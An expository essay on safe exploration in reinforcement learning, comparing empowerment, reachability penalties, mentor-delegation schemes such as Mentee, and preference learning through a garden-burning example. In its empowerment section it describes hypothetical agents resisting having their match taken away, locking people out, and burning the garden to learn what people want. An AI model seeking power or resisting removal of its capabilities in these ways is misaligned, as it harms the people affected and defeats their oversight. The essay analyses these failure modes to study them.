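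Empowerment, which one of the curiosity experiments combined with information gain, measures the agent's own options. It is the most information that the agent's actions can carry about the resulting state. In a world without chance, it equals the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about within its horizon.

Suppose an agent with a match can walk on 100 tiles, and could walk on another 150 if it burned the garden that blocks them. While the garden stands, the agent can reach 100 states in which the garden is intact and 250 in which it has burned. These 350 states give the agent an empowerment of 8.45 bits. After a fire, it can reach only the 250, which give 7.97 bits. A farsighted agent therefore spares the garden only to keep the option of burning it.

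The calculation leaves out what people can do with the garden. The agent could lock the gate and keep the key, shutting everyone else out for as long as it liked without losing anything itself. If people were about to take the match away, the agent's count would fall to 100 states, or 6.64 bits, so it would have a reason to stop them.

Empowerment is also an imperfect guard against learning traps. The sealed cell scores zero because it allows only one state, but 100 fully explored tiles score as high as 100 tiles the agent has never seen.

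A reachability penalty instead subtracts points when an action makes previously reachable states of the world unreachable. The agent earns nothing by acquiring new options, so it has less reason to seek control. Cohen and colleagues list a related, strict rule among existing approaches to safe exploration, under which the agent takes only actions that probably allow it to return to its current state.

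If an agent is standing beside the garden with a match, the penalty works without anyone specifying what gardens are worth. While the garden is intact, the agent can reach two states: the garden intact and the garden burned. Once the garden has burned, the agent can reach only the burned state, so the fire removes one of the two states it could reach before.

This works because gardens are easier to burn than to restore. But in the hallway, the doors lock and the agent can no longer affect the garden. Each door permanently rules out one of two states, the standing garden for door B and the burned garden for door D, so the penalties are equal and the agent is indifferent again. To break the tie, the designers would have to specify that the standing garden is the one worth keeping, which again requires them to list what people value.

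The penalty also depends on how finely the designers describe the world. If every arrangement of leaves and twigs is a separate state, the agent is penalized for each twig it steps on, but if the description includes only buildings, the agent can burn the garden without penalty.

The penalty also depends on what the current state is compared with. If the agent is penalized for any state that has become unreachable since it started, whoever caused the loss, it has a reason to stop people from felling their own trees. Penalizing it only for losses that would not have happened without it removes that reason, but then it has no reason to put out a fire that lightning started.

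Some harms don't make any state unreachable. An agent that keeps a horse thirsty could let it drink at any time, so the state where the horse has drunk stays reachable, and the penalty is zero however long the horse goes thirsty.

### Handing choices to a mentor

All these methods require designers to write down in advance what the agent must not do. A mentor, a trusted person or program that can choose for the agent, can instead show the agent what to do when a situation comes up.

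*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows how an agent can use an advisor's help to avoid traps. In each round, the agent either chooses an action itself or lets the advisor choose. When it delegates, it sees both the advisor's choice and the result. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run reward, and must always have at least a small chance of taking one that is best in the long run.

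This is enough to solve the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent delegates and watches which of the two actions the advisor takes. A reliable advisor never takes the one that leads to "Hell", so the agent learns which action is safe from one observation.

In general, Kosoy's agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before each step, it checks whether any hypothesis it still holds implies that the advisor would never take that step. If one does, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor. It also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

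Kosoy proves upper bounds on both the agent's average regret and the number of times it calls for help. If the agent's planning horizon grows ten-thousandfold, the regret bound falls to a tenth, while the bound on calls for help grows only tenfold. The proof assumes finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Doubling the number of hypotheses makes the regret bound almost three times as large.

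The same check can protect things the reward leaves out. Suppose the reward ignores the garden, but the advisor would never burn it. As long as the agent still holds the true hypothesis about its advisor, it won't burn the garden on its own initiative. However, if burning the garden were the only action that was best for reward, an advisor that refused would not meet Kosoy's second condition, so the guarantee about reward would no longer apply.

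Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, then propose an agent called Mentee, which works in a much wider class of worlds. Mentee maximizes expected reward when it acts for itself and leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn about the world and the mentor's habits by deferring to the mentor, the more likely it is to defer, up to a cap.

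The rule adds up expected gains over stretches of every length. With the constant from Cohen and colleagues' experiment, an expected gain of 2 bits over the next step would add 0.1 to the probability of deferring.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's chance of deferring goes to zero and that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They assume a prior with finite entropy over both worlds and mentors, with the true world and the true mentor among the hypotheses, and a limit on how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Like Inq's chance of exploring, Mentee's chance of deferring goes to zero because the agent has only a finite amount to learn.

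Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which each tile had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than BayesExp, Inq and a Thompson sampling agent, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, because it could return to reward dispensers that the mentor wandered past. It deferred to the mentor on only 6.7 per cent of its steps.

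The mentor in this test knew every trap, which most human mentors would not. But a mentor who acts, rather than vetoing an agent's proposals, doesn't need to recognize every danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out a complicated, disastrous series of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, yet might fail to veto it if an agent proposed it. They also warn that the guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration. Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalized badly from what it had seen.

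Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor, but a pure knowledge-seeker could not do so as easily. All of a knowledge-seeker's actions are exploration, so under this arrangement it would never act for itself while it had anything to learn.

Plaut and colleagues drop the assumption that the number of states is finite, since an agent in the real world may never meet exactly the same situation twice. Their agent first works out what it would do by default, then looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor, when asked, chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. It also asks at random from time to time, to keep improving its defaults.

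Plaut and colleagues define regret as how much less total reward the agent earns than the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that enters "Hell" when the mentor would have gone to "Heaven" therefore adds to its regret at every step, even if it does its best once inside. They prove that both regret and the number of questions the agent asks grow more slowly than time, so both become negligible per step over a long enough life.

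Because the agent never observes its reward, the theorem covers any reward function with values between 0 and 1, including one that gives 1 for each step on which the garden stands. So over a long life, the garden stands for nearly as large a share of the time as it would have if the mentor had been in charge, even though nobody told the agent that gardens matter. If the mentor would have burned the garden, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it survives.

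This result assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world, garden included, and can measure exactly how far each new situation is from earlier ones. It also assumes that what the mentor did in one situation would be nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the agent knows in advance a limited class of policies that contains the mentor's.

"Long enough" can be very long. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over a life of T steps. Leaving constants aside, over a million steps this share is about 3 per cent for n = 1, 53 per cent for n = 10 and 93 per cent for n = 100. With n = 10, it would take 10⁴⁴ steps to fall to 1 per cent. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that data collected beforehand could replace many of the questions.

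### Making human preferences the thing to learn

Keeping the knowledge-seeker's curiosity but directing it at people may seem simpler. Its hypotheses would then describe what people want, so it would have a reason to find out that they value the garden.

But as with the thirsty horse, the agent would have no reason to act on what it learned about people's wishes. Suppose it starts out thinking that people are equally likely to want the garden kept or replaced with a car park, and then learns that they want it kept. Neither watering the garden nor paving it would then tell the agent anything new about what they want, so both score zero.

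The agent may also learn in harmful ways. If people's answers are right 90 per cent of the time, asking whether they want the garden provides 0.53 bits. Burning the garden and watching how they react might settle the question, providing a full bit. Even after asking, the agent could gain the other 0.47 bits by burning it. Once the agent learned from people's grief that they had wanted the garden, it would have no reason to replant it.

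To make the agent act on what it learns, designers have to add an objective that uses the answer. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 100 for giving people whichever they want, the garden or the car park, and nothing otherwise. If it guesses, it averages 50. If it asks first, it gets 90, which is 40 more than guessing. If it burns the garden to find out, it can provide only the car park, which people want half the time, so it again averages 50. This agent therefore asks, and has no reason to burn the garden.

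Information is again a means to an end, as it was for the owner of the valley, so how well the agent protects the garden depends on how accurately it models the way people express what they want. Suppose that nine times out of ten, people politely say a car park would be fine, whatever they really want, but the agent treats such answers as 90 per cent reliable. The answers reveal nothing about what people want, yet after three people have said a car park would be fine, the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that they want one and paves the garden.
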